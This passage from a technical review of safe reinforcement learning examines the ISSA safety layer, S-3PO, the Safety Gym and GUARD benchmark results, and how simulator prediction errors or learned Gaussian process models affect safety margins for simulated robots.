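The simulator must also model how obstacles move. The hazards and pillars in the Safety Gym tests stand still, but other obstacles may not. If a cart approaches the robot head-on at 0.5 metres per second, with k = 0.5 seconds and a control period of 0.02 seconds, a simulator that treats the cart as stationary underestimates φ at the next state by 0.26. The distance the cart covers accounts for 0.01 of this error, and its speed, which φ multiplies by k, accounts for the other 0.25. For a person or another vehicle, the simulator needs a forecast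 of what they will do during the control period.

### Which action to store

When the safety layer replaces an action, the program can store either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out. Storing the executed action gives the wrong policy update, even though that action produced the reward.

For a single control with mean μ and standard deviation s, a basic policy-gradient method estimates how the return changes with μ by averaging

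(u − μ)/s² × advantage

over the stored actions u. Suppose that accelerations up to −2 are safe, that the policy has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and that every extra unit of executed acceleration adds one unit of return. Half of the proposals are above −2, and the layer replaces them with −2. Raising the mean slightly therefore changes only the other half, so the true gradient is 0.5. With proposals in the formula, the average is 0.5. With executed actions it is 0.34, even if the advantages are exact.

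Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, prove that when the safety layer returns the nearest safe action, the policy gradient estimate is unbiased if it combines the probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed action. The probability of the executed action is hard to define because a region of proposals can map to a single point on the edge of the safe action set, where the probability density becomes infinite.

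Their proof assumes smooth constraints with explicit formulas, which ISSA does not have, but a simpler argument covers ISSA. If the safety layer counts as part of the environment, the agent's action is the proposal, and everything after that is the environment's response. Ordinary policy-gradient theory then applies, as long as the probabilities of the possible responses depend only on the state and the proposal. ISSA's random search directions meet this condition, but changing k or the number of directions during training changes the environment.

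PPO's probability ratio is another reason to store the proposal. Suppose a policy with a mean of +3 and a standard deviation of 1 proposes 3.5, but the robot carries out −2. If an update moves the mean to 3.1, the ratio for 3.5 is 1.05, but the ratio for −2 is 0.60, far outside PPO's clipping range. Storing −2 with the probability of 3.5 is worse, because the ratio then starts at about four millionths and that step contributes almost nothing to the update. A programmer can catch this mistake by checking that every ratio equals 1 before the first update on a new batch.

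He's instructions for running PPO-ISSA give the algorithm option, ppo_adamba_sc, and the settings for the safety index, but do not specify which action the program stores. Anyone reusing the code would need to check this before interpreting the rewards. S-3PO, a later algorithm from the same laboratory, stores the proposed action.

The choice also matters for other learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. Gros and colleagues show that if Q-learning learns values only for safe actions, a layer that moves its choice to the nearest safe action can miss the best safe one. They recommend choosing the safe action with the highest value instead. This problem does not arise if the program learns a value for each proposed action that accounts for the layer's correction, because the layer is then part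 of the environment again.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare treating the safety layer as part of the environment with treating it as the last stage of the policy. The best achievable return is the same either way. They prove that the updates are also identical at every step for stochastic policies whose critic learns only state values. PPO trains this kind of policy, but they leave it out of the proof because its limit on the ratio of new to old action probabilities would need a separate derivation. For deterministic policies, the updates differ.

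### What the layer costs in reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety layer does not limit how good a policy can become, although researchers often assume that safety layers do. The perfect layer keeps the robot in the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever, and it changes an action only if that action would take the robot out of the set. It therefore leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe. As a result, the best return behind the layer equals the best return of any safe policy, provided that the same layer stays in place after training.

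ISSA is not perfect in this sense, because it makes the robot brake earlier than necessary. The same reasoning therefore shows only that training can reach the best policy among those ISSA permits, which exclude any policy that gains by braking late.

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a square wall. One of their two safety layers simulates the proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and accepts the action if the car comes to a safe stop. Over five random seeds per task, this layer allowed no violations. An agent trained with it matched the final return of one trained without a layer on the first task, and learned faster and reached a higher final return on the second. The other layer, which used a learned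 estimate of safety instead of simulating a stop, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a layer.

### Why the policy may be unsafe on its own

In the worked search on the dry floor, the layer turns a proposal of +3 into −2, and it would turn +5 into roughly the same action. Both proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the reward does not teach the agent to propose +3 rather than +5, or to propose −2 itself. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. In their illustration, a simulated quadrotor's policy trained for 50 update steps behind a layer, and its proposals never reached the safe action set. If someone then removes the layer, the robot carries out the policy's proposals uncorrected.

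A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The penalty needs careful scaling because it can outweigh the task reward. If the safety layer replaces a proposal of +3 with −2, the squared distance is 25, so a weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.25. In the Goal task, a robot that drives straight to the goal at 1 metre per second earns only 0.02 per 0.02-second step. The penalty also makes a stochastic policy more cautious than necessary. If its mean action is at the edge of the safe range, the penalty applies to half of its proposals, so it learns to keep the mean some way inside.

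### S-3PO: charging for what the layer prevented

Distance between actions is a poor measure of danger, because a large change in steering may barely affect φ while a small change in braking may affect it a lot. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures danger by φ instead. Its algorithm, S-3PO (safe set guided state-wise constrained policy optimization), trains a policy behind ISSA and aims to make it safe without ISSA. Sun and colleagues presented the algorithm at a conference on learning and control in June 2025.

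Whenever the layer replaces a proposal u with a safe action u*, S-3PO charges the agent an imaginary cost:

Δφ = φ(f(x, u)) − φ(f(x, u*))

This cost is how much higher φ would have been after the proposal. It is zero for a safe proposal and positive for an unsafe one. In the worked search, with a control period of 0.02 seconds, the cost is 0.021 for a proposal of +3 and 0.029 for +5, so the agent can now tell the two apart. The layer has already queried both u and u*, so computing the cost takes no extra simulation.

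S-3PO requires the expected largest imaginary cost in a run to be zero, rather than subtracting this cost from the reward. Learning algorithms handle sums more easily than maximums, so it rewrites the maximum as a sum by including the largest cost so far in the state and counting only increases above it. For example, costs of 0, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 are counted as 0, 0.02, 0 and 0.01, which add up to the maximum of 0.03.

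The update builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. S-3PO searches within that limit for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies an upper bound on the imaginary cost. Estimation errors can mean that no such policy exists, in which case the update only reduces the cost. Early in training, S-3PO accepts updates that lower the reward, but later it rejects them, so the agent learns to be safe before it learns to perform well.

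A third network predicts how much more the maximum will rise before the run ends. This amount cannot increase as the run goes on, so S-3PO penalizes predictions that exceed the previous step's target. In a test of six penalty weights, larger weights led to fewer violations.

Sun and colleagues prove that if a policy starts with φ ≤ 0 and has no imaginary cost during a run behind the layer, it follows the same path without the layer, and φ never becomes positive. This is because the layer never changed the policy's actions. They also prove that training converges to a policy whose expected imaginary cost is zero, but leave open whether such a policy is safe without the layer. Because the cost is never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero would mean no cost in practically every run, so by the first result the policy would, in theory, be safe without the layer. A policy whose expected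 cost is small but not zero, as in their experiments, has no such guarantee.

The tests use GUARD, a benchmark with tasks like those of Safety Gym. Four robots move to goals: the wheeled Point and the three-link Swimmer, with two controls each; the four-legged Ant, with eight; and the two-legged Walker, with ten. The researchers trained the policy for 200 rounds of 30,000 steps (250 rounds for Walker) and ran it without the safety layer for 10,000 steps after each round.

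They compared S-3PO with plain TRPO, with TRPO behind ISSA (TRPO-ISSA), and with four algorithms that constrain costs but have no safety layer: CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and SCPO. SCPO comes from the same laboratory and, like S-3PO, constrains the largest cost in a run. The table gives results from the final round, averaged over two random seeds. "Interventions" is the share of steps that triggered ISSA. Costs are per run, measured without the layer. For hazards, the cost at each step is how deep the robot is inside the danger zone, and for pillars it is 1 if the robot is touching one.

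| Robot and obstacles | Interventions: TRPO-ISSA | Interventions: S-3PO | Cost: TRPO-ISSA | Cost: SCPO | Cost: S-3PO | Return of S-3PO relative to TRPO-ISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 27.1% | 2.9% | 0 | 0.033 | 0 | −4% |
| Point, 4 hazards | 17.8% | 1.2% | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0 | −5% |
| Point, 8 hazards | 34.3% | 3.4% | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.171 | −6% |
| Point, 1 pillar | 31.7% | 0.6% | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | −2% |
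| Point, 4 pillars | 20.4% | 1.2% | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.011 | −13% |
| Point, 8 pillars | 35.2% | 2.3% | 0.691 | 0.259 | 0.015 | −22% |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 12.4% | 3.8% | 0.260 | 0.392 | 0.031 | +1% |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 2.8% | 0.01% | 0.383 | 0.238 | 0 | −17% |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.354 | 0.142 | 0.344 | −1% |

S-3PO greatly reduces how often the safety layer has to act, except with Walker. Without the layer, its policies have a lower safety cost than TRPO-ISSA's on six of the nine tasks and a higher cost on one, Point with eight hazards. SCPO does better than S-3PO on three tasks. With only two seeds, the small differences may be due to chance. Return drops most for Point with eight pillars, where avoiding every correction probably requires long detours.

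A policy trained with TRPO-ISSA can depend on its safety layer. Among eight pillars, its safety cost per run is 0.07 with the layer and 0.69 without it, which is still below plain TRPO's 3.16. During training, the layer slows a robot that drives at a pillar, and the lost time gives the agent some reason to go around.

Sun and colleagues say S-3PO has zero violations during training, but their results support this only for some robots. In the final round, with the layer active, Walker still had a cost of 0.27 per run. TRPO-ISSA had a positive cost on seven of the nine tasks. For Ant it was 0.35, compared with 0.36 for plain TRPO, so the layer hardly protected this robot. S-3PO's zero cost for Ant must therefore come mainly from the learned policy, since the layer acted on only one step in 10,000.

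A likely reason is that ISSA's rule for the index assumes the robot can produce any permitted combination of acceleration and turning at any moment, which a robot in mid-stride cannot do. With several obstacles, two may also be critical at once. On Point with four hazards, Sun and colleagues also replaced the imaginary cost with one based on the size of the correction, and the policy then violated the constraint more often.

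### What to log during training

The intervention rate shows how much the agent relies on the layer. In the final round, TRPO-ISSA still needed corrections on 12 to 35 percent of steps with Point and Swimmer. If the rate falls while the return holds steady, the agent is probably learning to propose safe actions. If the return falls too, the agent may be keeping away from obstacles, including those near its goal. The rate means little without the cost, because a layer that misses dangers also intervenes rarely. This happened with Ant, where the layer intervened on under 3 percent of steps, which would have looked like success to a practitioner who logged only interventions.

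The distance between the proposed and executed actions shows whether the proposals are drifting. Since all proposals beyond the edge can earn the same reward, an agent without a penalty may start proposing full acceleration where it used to propose slight acceleration, while the intervention rate stays the same. It helps to log this distance separately for each control, as a share of its range, together with the imaginary cost. Large corrections with a small imaginary cost suggest that the search is returning actions farther from the proposal than necessary, and more search directions may help.

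ISSA's second phase should run rarely. With the usual number of directions, at most about 2 percent of the timed test searches needed it. If the second phase starts to run more often, the agent may be spending more time in states with few safe actions, such as fast approaches or gaps between obstacles. The log should include the state, the number of queries and whether the search reached its time limit, so the designer can repeat the search from the same state with more directions, a different first step or a larger k.

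## What the Safety Gym experiments show

Most of the evidence on how ISSA performs comes from Safety Gym, where PPO-ISSA had no safety violations and earned nearly as much reward as algorithms that had many. Before expecting the same result on another robot, a designer needs to know how hard the tasks were and what information each algorithm had.

### The tasks and settings

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) measures how safely agents behave while they learn in a cluttered arena. The robot receives a cost, separate from the reward, whenever it does something unsafe. Zhao and colleagues used two of the three robots, the wheeled Point and the four-legged Doggo, and two of the three tasks, Goal and Push. In Push, the robot has to push a box into the target circle.

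The obstacles are either hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive across, or pillars, which are solid. Both have the same costs as in Sun and colleagues' tests. None of them moves, although Safety Gym also offers moving obstacles called gremlins.

Zhao and colleagues built eight settings for Point, each with one or four obstacles and a d_min of 0.05 or 0.15 metres. For a hazard, d_min is the radius. For a pillar, it includes the radii of both the pillar and the robot, so the pillar's radius must be less than 0.15 metres.

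The Push reward is the sum of two terms. The first is the reduction in the box's distance to the target. In the papers, the second is the reduction in the robot's distance to the target. In *engine.py*, which holds Safety Gym's default settings, the second is the reduction in the robot's distance to the box, which makes more sense for pushing.

The researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds per setting. ISSA used n = 1 and η = 0 in every setting, with k = 0.375 for the smaller hazards and 0.5 for everything else. With n = 1, the design rule doesn't contain d_min, so it gives no reason to change k with hazard size. If Point can brake as hard as it accelerates, at 2.5 metres per second squared, k = 0.375 satisfies the rule up to a top speed of 0.94 metres per second, and k = 0.5 satisfies it up to 1.25 metres per second.

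### Four algorithms for comparison

Plain PPO ignores the cost and serves as the reference. The other three algorithms try to limit it.

PPO-Lagrangian multiplies the cost by a weight that changes during training, then subtracts the result from the reward. OpenAI compares the weight to a fine for collisions that rises until a self-driving car has few enough collisions. Because Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, the weight can never decrease.

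At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost stays within the limit. Here too the researchers set the limit to zero. They left the other settings of both algorithms at Safety Gym's defaults.

PPO-SL adds the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. Instead of querying a simulator, this layer predicts the next cost with the model

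c(next state) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u

where c is the cost and g is a neural network that depends on the state. It then picks the nearest action whose predicted cost is acceptable.

Zhao and colleagues argue that PPO-Lagrangian and CPO fail because both learn the constraint by trial and error. They say PPO-SL fails because its model is linear and because it tests actions with the user's cost function, so the safety layer may have no action that lowers the cost.

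The cost function probably matters more. Choosing full braking instead of full acceleration changes Point's distance to a hazard by only 1 millimetre over one control period of 0.02 seconds, so even a perfect model of the cost would give the layer almost no basis for choosing between them. The same choice changes φ by 0.051 with k = 0.5. Running PPO-SL with φ in place of the cost would distinguish between the two explanations, but Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

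Results from another team fit this account. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Dalal's layer on six tasks with a different learning algorithm, TD3. In one task, where a four-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit, the layer reduced the trained robot's violations from 95 to 13 percent of steps. In the Safety Gym task, where the robot had to avoid hazards, the layer reduced violations only from 5.4 to 5.2 percent. A single action can change a robot's speed immediately, but changing its position much takes many actions. Zhang and colleagues themselves blame errors in the linear model and the fact that the layer looks only one step ahead.

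### The scores

The first table gives the average return per run at the end of training, scaled so that plain PPO's return is 1. The last column divides PPO-ISSA's return by the average of the other three.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO-SL | PPO-ISSA | PPO-ISSA relative to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.05 m | 1.003 | 1.012 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 106% |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.05 m | 0.983 | 1.022 | 1.014 | 0.961 | 95% |
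| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.15 m | 1.086 | 1.011 | 1.018 | 1.008 | 97% |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.15 m | 0.948 | 0.932 | 1.038 | 0.895 | 92% |
| Goal, 1 pillar, 0.15 m | 0.968 | 0.976 | 1.017 | 1.056 | 107% |
| Goal, 4 pillars, 0.15 m | 1.035 | 1.060 | 1.094 | 0.965 | 91% |
| Push, 1 hazard, 0.15 m | 1.124 | 0.872 | 1.107 | 0.841 | 81% |
| Push, 4 hazards, 0.15 m | 0.720 | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.727 | 91% |

The second table gives the average cost per run, again with plain PPO as 1.

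| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO-SL | PPO-ISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.05 m | 1.587 | 1.052 | 1.031 | 0 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.05 m | 0.702 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0 |
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.15 m | 0.338 | 0.553 | 0.898 | 0 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.15 m | 0.581 | 0.328 | 0.948 | 0 |
| Goal, 1 pillar, 0.15 m | 0.196 | 0.328 | 0.948 | 0 |
| Goal, 4 pillars, 0.15 m | 0.105 | 0.304 | 1.055 | 0 |
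| Push, 1 hazard, 0.15 m | 0.356 | 0.231 | 0.685 | 0 |
| Push, 4 hazards, 0.15 m | 0.631 | 0.328 | 1.084 | 0 |

PPO-ISSA's average cost over the whole of training is also zero, which matters more for a method meant to be safe from the first step. The other three average between 0.16 and 1.21 times PPO's cost.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian cut the final cost roughly in half on average, and PPO-SL hardly changes it. CPO has a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian in five of the eight settings, whereas OpenAI had found Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO" on Safety Gym. The limit of zero may explain some of the difference.

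A few of the reported costs look like copying errors. PPO-SL's costs are 0.948 per run and 1.063 over training both with four hazards of 0.15 metres and with one pillar. CPO's cost per run is 0.328 in three settings. These entries don't affect the returns or PPO-ISSA's zero costs.

### Where "95% ± 9%" comes from

All three versions of the paper report that PPO-ISSA gains 95% ± 9% of the reward of "state-of-the-art safe DRL [deep reinforcement learning] methods". Those methods are PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and PPO-SL, which all violate the constraint in every setting. The researchers probably calculated the figure by dividing PPO-ISSA's return by each method's return, which gives 24 ratios with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 9%. Averaging the last column of the first table also gives 95%, but with a standard deviation of 8%.

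The 9 percent therefore measures how much the ratio varies between settings and algorithms. It is not a margin of error and does not include variation between random seeds, which the table of scores leaves out.

Some of the returns suggest that this variation is considerable. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, but PPO-SL beats plain PPO in seven of the eight settings, and PPO-Lagrangian and CPO each beat plain PPO in four. Some constraints may help an agent learn faster, for example by keeping it from getting stuck against a pillar. Chance probably explains much of the rest, so differences of a few percent between algorithms mean little. That includes PPO-ISSA's apparent gains of 6 to 8 percent over PPO with one small hazard or one pillar.

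Plain PPO is the more natural baseline for measuring how much the safety layer reduces return, because it is the same learning algorithm without that layer. On average, PPO-ISSA's return is 94 percent of PPO's, with a range from 73 to 108 percent.

### Why pushing a box costs more

The average combines results that differ greatly between the tasks. PPO-ISSA earns 99 percent of PPO's return in the six Goal settings and 78 percent in the two Push settings. Within the Goal task, it earns 105 percent with one obstacle and 94 percent with four.

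The way Safety Gym places objects helps to explain this. Every object has a keepout radius, and Safety Gym places objects so that the circles with these radii do not overlap. The default radius is 0.4 metres for both hazards and the target, so the target's centre is at least 0.8 metres from the centre of any hazard. The target circle has a radius of 0.3 metres, so all of it is at least 0.5 metres from the centre of any hazard. If Zhao and colleagues kept these defaults, Point never had to go near a hazard to collect the reward and only had to drive around those in its way.

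In the Push task, the robot has less freedom to choose its route because it has to be behind the box. The default keepout radius for the box is 0.2 metres, so the box may start as close as 0.6 metres to the centre of a hazard. The box extends 0.2 metres from its centre, so a robot with a radius of 0.1 metres may have to stand 0.3 metres from the hazard's centre to push it. At that distance, with k = 0.5 and a margin σ of 0.04, the condition φ ≤ 0 limits the robot's speed towards the hazard to 0.22 metres per second.

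A hazard can also lie between the box and the target. Plain PPO can push the box straight across the hazard, violating the safety constraint. With ISSA, the robot has to stop or push the box around the hazard, which takes longer and is harder to learn.

With four hazards, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also lose reward, earning 72 and 76 percent of PPO's return, about the same as PPO-ISSA's 73, and both still enter the hazards. With one hazard, CPO earns 13 percent less than PPO, while PPO-Lagrangian earns 12 percent more. Two settings are too few to show how the loss depends on the number of obstacles, but a designer whose robot has to handle objects should not expect to keep 95 percent of the reward.

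### Doggo

Zhao and colleagues also trained Doggo on the Goal task with one hazard of 0.15 metres, again with five seeds. The state has 80 dimensions. PPO-ISSA had no violations and a higher return than every other algorithm they compared, including plain PPO. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had much lower returns than PPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that constrained algorithms struggle to learn complex movement, and note that OpenAI's tests on Safety Gym had similar results.

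The safety result is surprising because a legged robot hardly fits the design rule's assumption about acceleration and turn rate. Zhao and colleagues state that both robots' low-level velocity controllers meet this assumption, but the safety layer searches Doggo's 12 joint commands, whose possible immediate effects depend on which feet are on the ground.

One possible explanation is that Doggo moves slowly enough for the layer to stop it with little braking. Another is that a single small hazard rarely puts the robot in a state that needs a strong correction. A plot of φ during the runs, or a count of the searches that found no safe action, would help decide between them.

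The Doggo result shows that ISSA can work on a robot with many controls, but this success does not seem to carry over to other legged robots. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ISSA hardly protected the four-legged Ant.

### Only ISSA could query the simulator

ISSA's predictions in Safety Gym are exact, so if φ is zero or less, an action that passes the test cannot raise it above zero. PPO-ISSA can violate the constraint in these runs only if no safe action exists, the search fails to find one, or the index allows the robot to enter the forbidden zone. The zero violations for Point are evidence that none of these failures occurred. Because the predictions were exact, the results do not show whether ISSA can tolerate prediction errors.

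Safety Gym could have introduced such errors. In *engine.py*, one setting adds random noise to every action, and another varies the number of physics steps for which the robot holds each action. Both are off by default.

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO can learn that an action is dangerous only by having the robot carry it out. ISSA tries the same kind of action in the simulator and then rewinds, without recording a violation. If a correction takes 100 queries and a quarter of the proposed actions need correcting, ISSA simulates about 26 steps for every step the robot takes. Comparing the methods by number of training steps leaves out these simulated steps.

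The comparison is fair for a user who has an accurate simulator and wants to know whether to use it. It does not show that ISSA uses the simulator better than another method would, which would require testing it against a method with the same access. Oh and colleagues' layer, which simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, would be a good choice. An even simpler method would query the simulator about full braking in a straight line whenever the proposed action fails the safety check. If this method earned nearly as much reward as ISSA, the search for the nearest safe action would hardly be worth its computing time.

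ISSA also has better information about the obstacles. The policy network receives lidar readings of how close the nearest object is in each of 16 sectors around the robot, while the safety layer computes φ from the simulator's exact positions and speeds. On a physical robot, the layer would have to estimate both from sensors.

Methods that learn without a model have not come close to zero violations on such tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods in Safety Gym, and the safest, which was their own, still had a violation on 1.5 percent of steps after training. It also earned less than half the return of the unconstrained algorithm. Their settings differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that access to a simulator helps a great deal.

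### How much the zero covers

Zero violations is stronger evidence of safety in a longer test. Zhao and colleagues state that each training iteration has 30,000 steps, but their text doesn't say how many iterations they ran. With Safety Gym's default of 1,000 steps per run, an iteration is 30 runs. If training lasted 200 iterations, as it did for most robots in Sun and colleagues' later experiments, five seeds would make 30,000 runs per setting.

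A common rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in N independent trials, its probability is below 3/N with 95 percent confidence. For 30,000 runs, the bound is one violation in 10,000 runs. That is strong evidence for a simulated robot, but at 0.02 seconds per step the runs total only about a week of driving. The policy also changes during training, so the bound applies to the average violation rate over training.

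The arena was also fairly empty. One hazard with a radius of 0.05 metres covers 0.05 percent of the default arena, which is 4 metres square, and four with a radius of 0.15 metres cover 1.8 percent. With one hazard of the smallest size, Zhao and colleagues found nearly the same costs for PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, and PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was higher than PPO's. Robots probably entered the hazard so rarely in that setting that the differences in cost are mostly noise.

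The settings with four obstacles met the first theorem's assumption of a single critical obstacle only if the obstacles were far enough apart. At 1 metre per second, with k = 0.5, d_min = 0.15 and σ = 0.04 (the value in the example command that He gives with the code), an obstacle straight ahead becomes critical at 0.69 metres. Two obstacles can then both be critical for a robot driving between them if their centres are up to about 0.78 metres apart. The default keepout radii put hazards at least 0.8 metres apart and pillars at least 0.6, so four hazards would just satisfy the assumption, but four pillars might not. At 1.25 metres per second, two obstacles can both be critical when they are up to 0.91 metres apart, so hazards could break the assumption as well.

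All the obstacles stand still, so a breach would do little harm. None of the eight settings uses gremlins, Safety Gym's moving obstacles, which could have closed in on the agent from different sides. The lack of violations with four obstacles is therefore weak evidence that the method would be safe in crowds or traffic. Sun and colleagues recorded violations with the layer in use among four and eight obstacles, though they used a different learning algorithm and different tasks.

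The main runs also do not test finite-time convergence, because they set η to zero. With the default spacing, every run also starts with φ below zero, since the robot is at rest and at least 0.7 metres from the centre of any obstacle. The exponent n was always 1, so the scores do not show whether a larger value would raise or lower the reward.

### Later benchmarks and tests by others

Safety Gym is now an old benchmark, and its engine depends on mujoco-py, an early Python interface to MuJoCo that newer software has replaced. Safety-Gymnasium carries on many of the same tasks with an updated engine. Its *Goal* page lists the standard versions of the Goal task, which come from Safety Gym. Of the two with obstacles, the easier has eight hazards and one vase, and the harder has ten of each. Both are more crowded than any setting in which Zhao and colleagues compared the algorithms.

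The laboratory that developed ISSA has its own successor to Safety Gym, *GUARD* (2023), which extends it with more robots, tasks, algorithms and kinds of constraint. The 2025 paper on ISSA mentions several newer benchmarks but keeps the Safety Gym results and compares ISSA with the same algorithms as in 2021.

Other researchers have cited ISSA without testing it. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they wanted methods that need neither a known model nor a "carefully designed energy function", meaning the safety index. They class ISSA with methods that allow no violations during training, whereas they aim for a policy that is safe by the end of training. The distinction is reasonable, but it means ISSA has no score in a benchmark run by an outside team.

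The later work that uses ISSA comes from the same laboratory. It includes Sun and colleagues' tests and a version by Zhao, He and Liu (2023) that allows for uncertainty in the model. The 2025 paper, published four years after the algorithm first appeared, cites no independent replication of the Safety Gym results and no test of ISSA on a physical robot.

A replication can start from He's code, which includes its own copy of Safety Gym. The example settings in the code differ from those used for the published scores. They use k = 1, which makes φ reach zero 1.19 metres from an obstacle at a speed of 1 metre per second, compared with 0.69 metres for k = 0.5. A robot with these settings would brake much earlier and probably earn less reward. The 2025 paper's table of index parameters gives n, k and η but not σ, so a replication would have to try several values of σ. It should also report the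 number of training steps and the spacing of the obstacles along with the scores.

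## When the simulator is inexact or missing

ISSA's predictions were exact in Safety Gym, but no simulator predicts a physical robot's behaviour exactly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that they do not analyse the black-box model's accuracy, which leaves open how large an error the safety test can tolerate. A short derivation gives this limit for the index with n = 1.

### The margin for a given error

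Suppose the simulator's prediction of the next distance d is off by at most e_d, and its prediction of ḋ by at most e_v. Since φ = σ + d_min − d − k·ḋ, the predicted φ can be too low by as much as e_d + k·e_v. To be sure about the real next state, the layer has to subtract this amount from the permitted value:

φ(predicted next state) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0} − (e_d + k·e_v)

With k = 0.5 seconds, a distance error of 0.01 metres and a speed error of 0.05 metres per second, the margin is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.035 metres.

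The example robot cannot always meet this test. If φ is zero and the robot is heading straight for the obstacle at top speed, the predicted next φ must be −0.035 or lower. Full braking lowers φ by only 0.031 in a 0.02-second step, so no action passes, even though k is well above the minimum set by the design rule.

A larger k helps a little, because one step of full braking changes the robot's speed by 0.1 metres per second, twice the speed error. Raising k by 0.1 seconds therefore adds 0.01 to the decrease that full braking achieves and only 0.005 to the margin. At k = 0.58 both are 0.039, so full braking just passes.

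A shorter control period can make the problem worse. If the period is 0.01 seconds, full braking lowers φ by only 0.015, while the margin is still 0.035. One step changes the speed by 0.05 metres per second, which is no more than the error, so no value of k is large enough. With a period of 0.05 seconds, full braking would lower φ by 0.081, but the rule for a real control period then requires σ above 0.05, and the robot reacts later.

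Whether the margin shrinks with the period depends on the source of the error. A biased speed sensor is wrong by the same amount at any period, but if the simulator's braking model is wrong, the error in the predicted speed builds up over the step, so halving the period halves that error. With k = 0.5, full braking at top speed still lowers φ if the real deceleration is up to about 3 metres per second squared below the predicted 5, whether the period is 0.01 or 0.02 seconds. With k = 0.2, the smallest value the first design rule allows, the shortfall can be only about 0.2.

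Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, measured how much such a margin helps. They gave a simulated cartpole (a cart that balances a pole) a model with the wrong masses and pole length, and a simulated quadrotor a model with the wrong mass and no wind. Each robot learned the remaining dynamics from its own data, while a safety layer replaced the planner's action with the nearest one that satisfied a control barrier condition. The layer set its margin from recent prediction errors, at a size meant to cover 98 percent of them. The table gives the share of 100 experiments in which the robot never left the safe set during training.

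| Robot | No safety layer | Layer without margin | Layer with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Without the margin, the violations were small. The cartpole's worst barrier value averaged −0.013, on a scale where a cart at rest in the centre scores 1. Zhou and colleagues compare the 2 percent failure probability with the share of unsafe experiments, but that probability applies to each prediction, and every experiment contains many predictions. A prediction error slightly larger than the margin seldom takes the robot out of the safe set, which probably explains why the results are better than a 2 percent failure rate per prediction would suggest. Unlike ISSA, the method needs an approximate physical model and assumes that the action enters linearly.

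### Learning the model from a grid of states

Zhao, He and Liu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, adapt ISSA to robots without a simulator. They learn a model from recorded transitions and use a margin that depends on the state and the action. Zhao, He and Liu (2022) give the proofs and further results in a longer preprint with the same title.

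The model is a Gaussian process, which interpolates between recorded examples and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. If the measurements are exact, the standard deviation is zero at the recorded examples and grows with the distance from them. Before the robot starts to learn its task, the designer does the following:

1. Cover the range of states with a grid, so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid state.
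2. At each grid state, try actions until one raises ḋ by a sufficient amount. The threshold is half of the increase that the robot can achieve in one step in its least favourable state. Record the state, the action and the next state.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to these records, one for each grid state.
4. Check whether τ is small enough, using a formula that compares the achievable increase in ḋ with the possible errors between grid states. If it is too large, make the grid finer and start again.
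5. Set σ = 0 and n = 1, and calculate k from the records.

The rule for k is easy to follow if we first ignore the errors. Let d′ and ḋ′ be the values after the recorded action. The action changes φ by (d − d′) − k·(ḋ′ − ḋ), so φ falls by at least η if

k ≥ (η + d − d′) / (ḋ′ − ḋ)

The full rule subtracts an allowance for errors from the denominator, takes the largest result over all grid states and requires k to be greater than 1. The allowance belongs in the denominator because a speed error affects φ in proportion to k, as in the example above. If the allowance is larger than the increase in ḋ, no k is large enough. The version to implement is the one in the proof, because the theorem has two signs reversed in both the preprint and the published paper. As a result, the theorem adds most of the allowance to the denominator and gives a k that is too small.

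While the robot learns, the safety layer runs the same search as ISSA, but each query goes to the Gaussian process and returns an upper bound on the next φ:

U(x, u) = φ(μ(x, u)) + L·β·s(x, u)

Here μ is the predicted next state, s is its standard deviation, and β is the number of standard deviations needed for the chosen confidence. The constant L is the most that φ can change per unit of change in the state. An action passes if U is below max{φ(x) − η, 0}. An action unlike any in the records can therefore fail solely because its predicted outcome is too uncertain.

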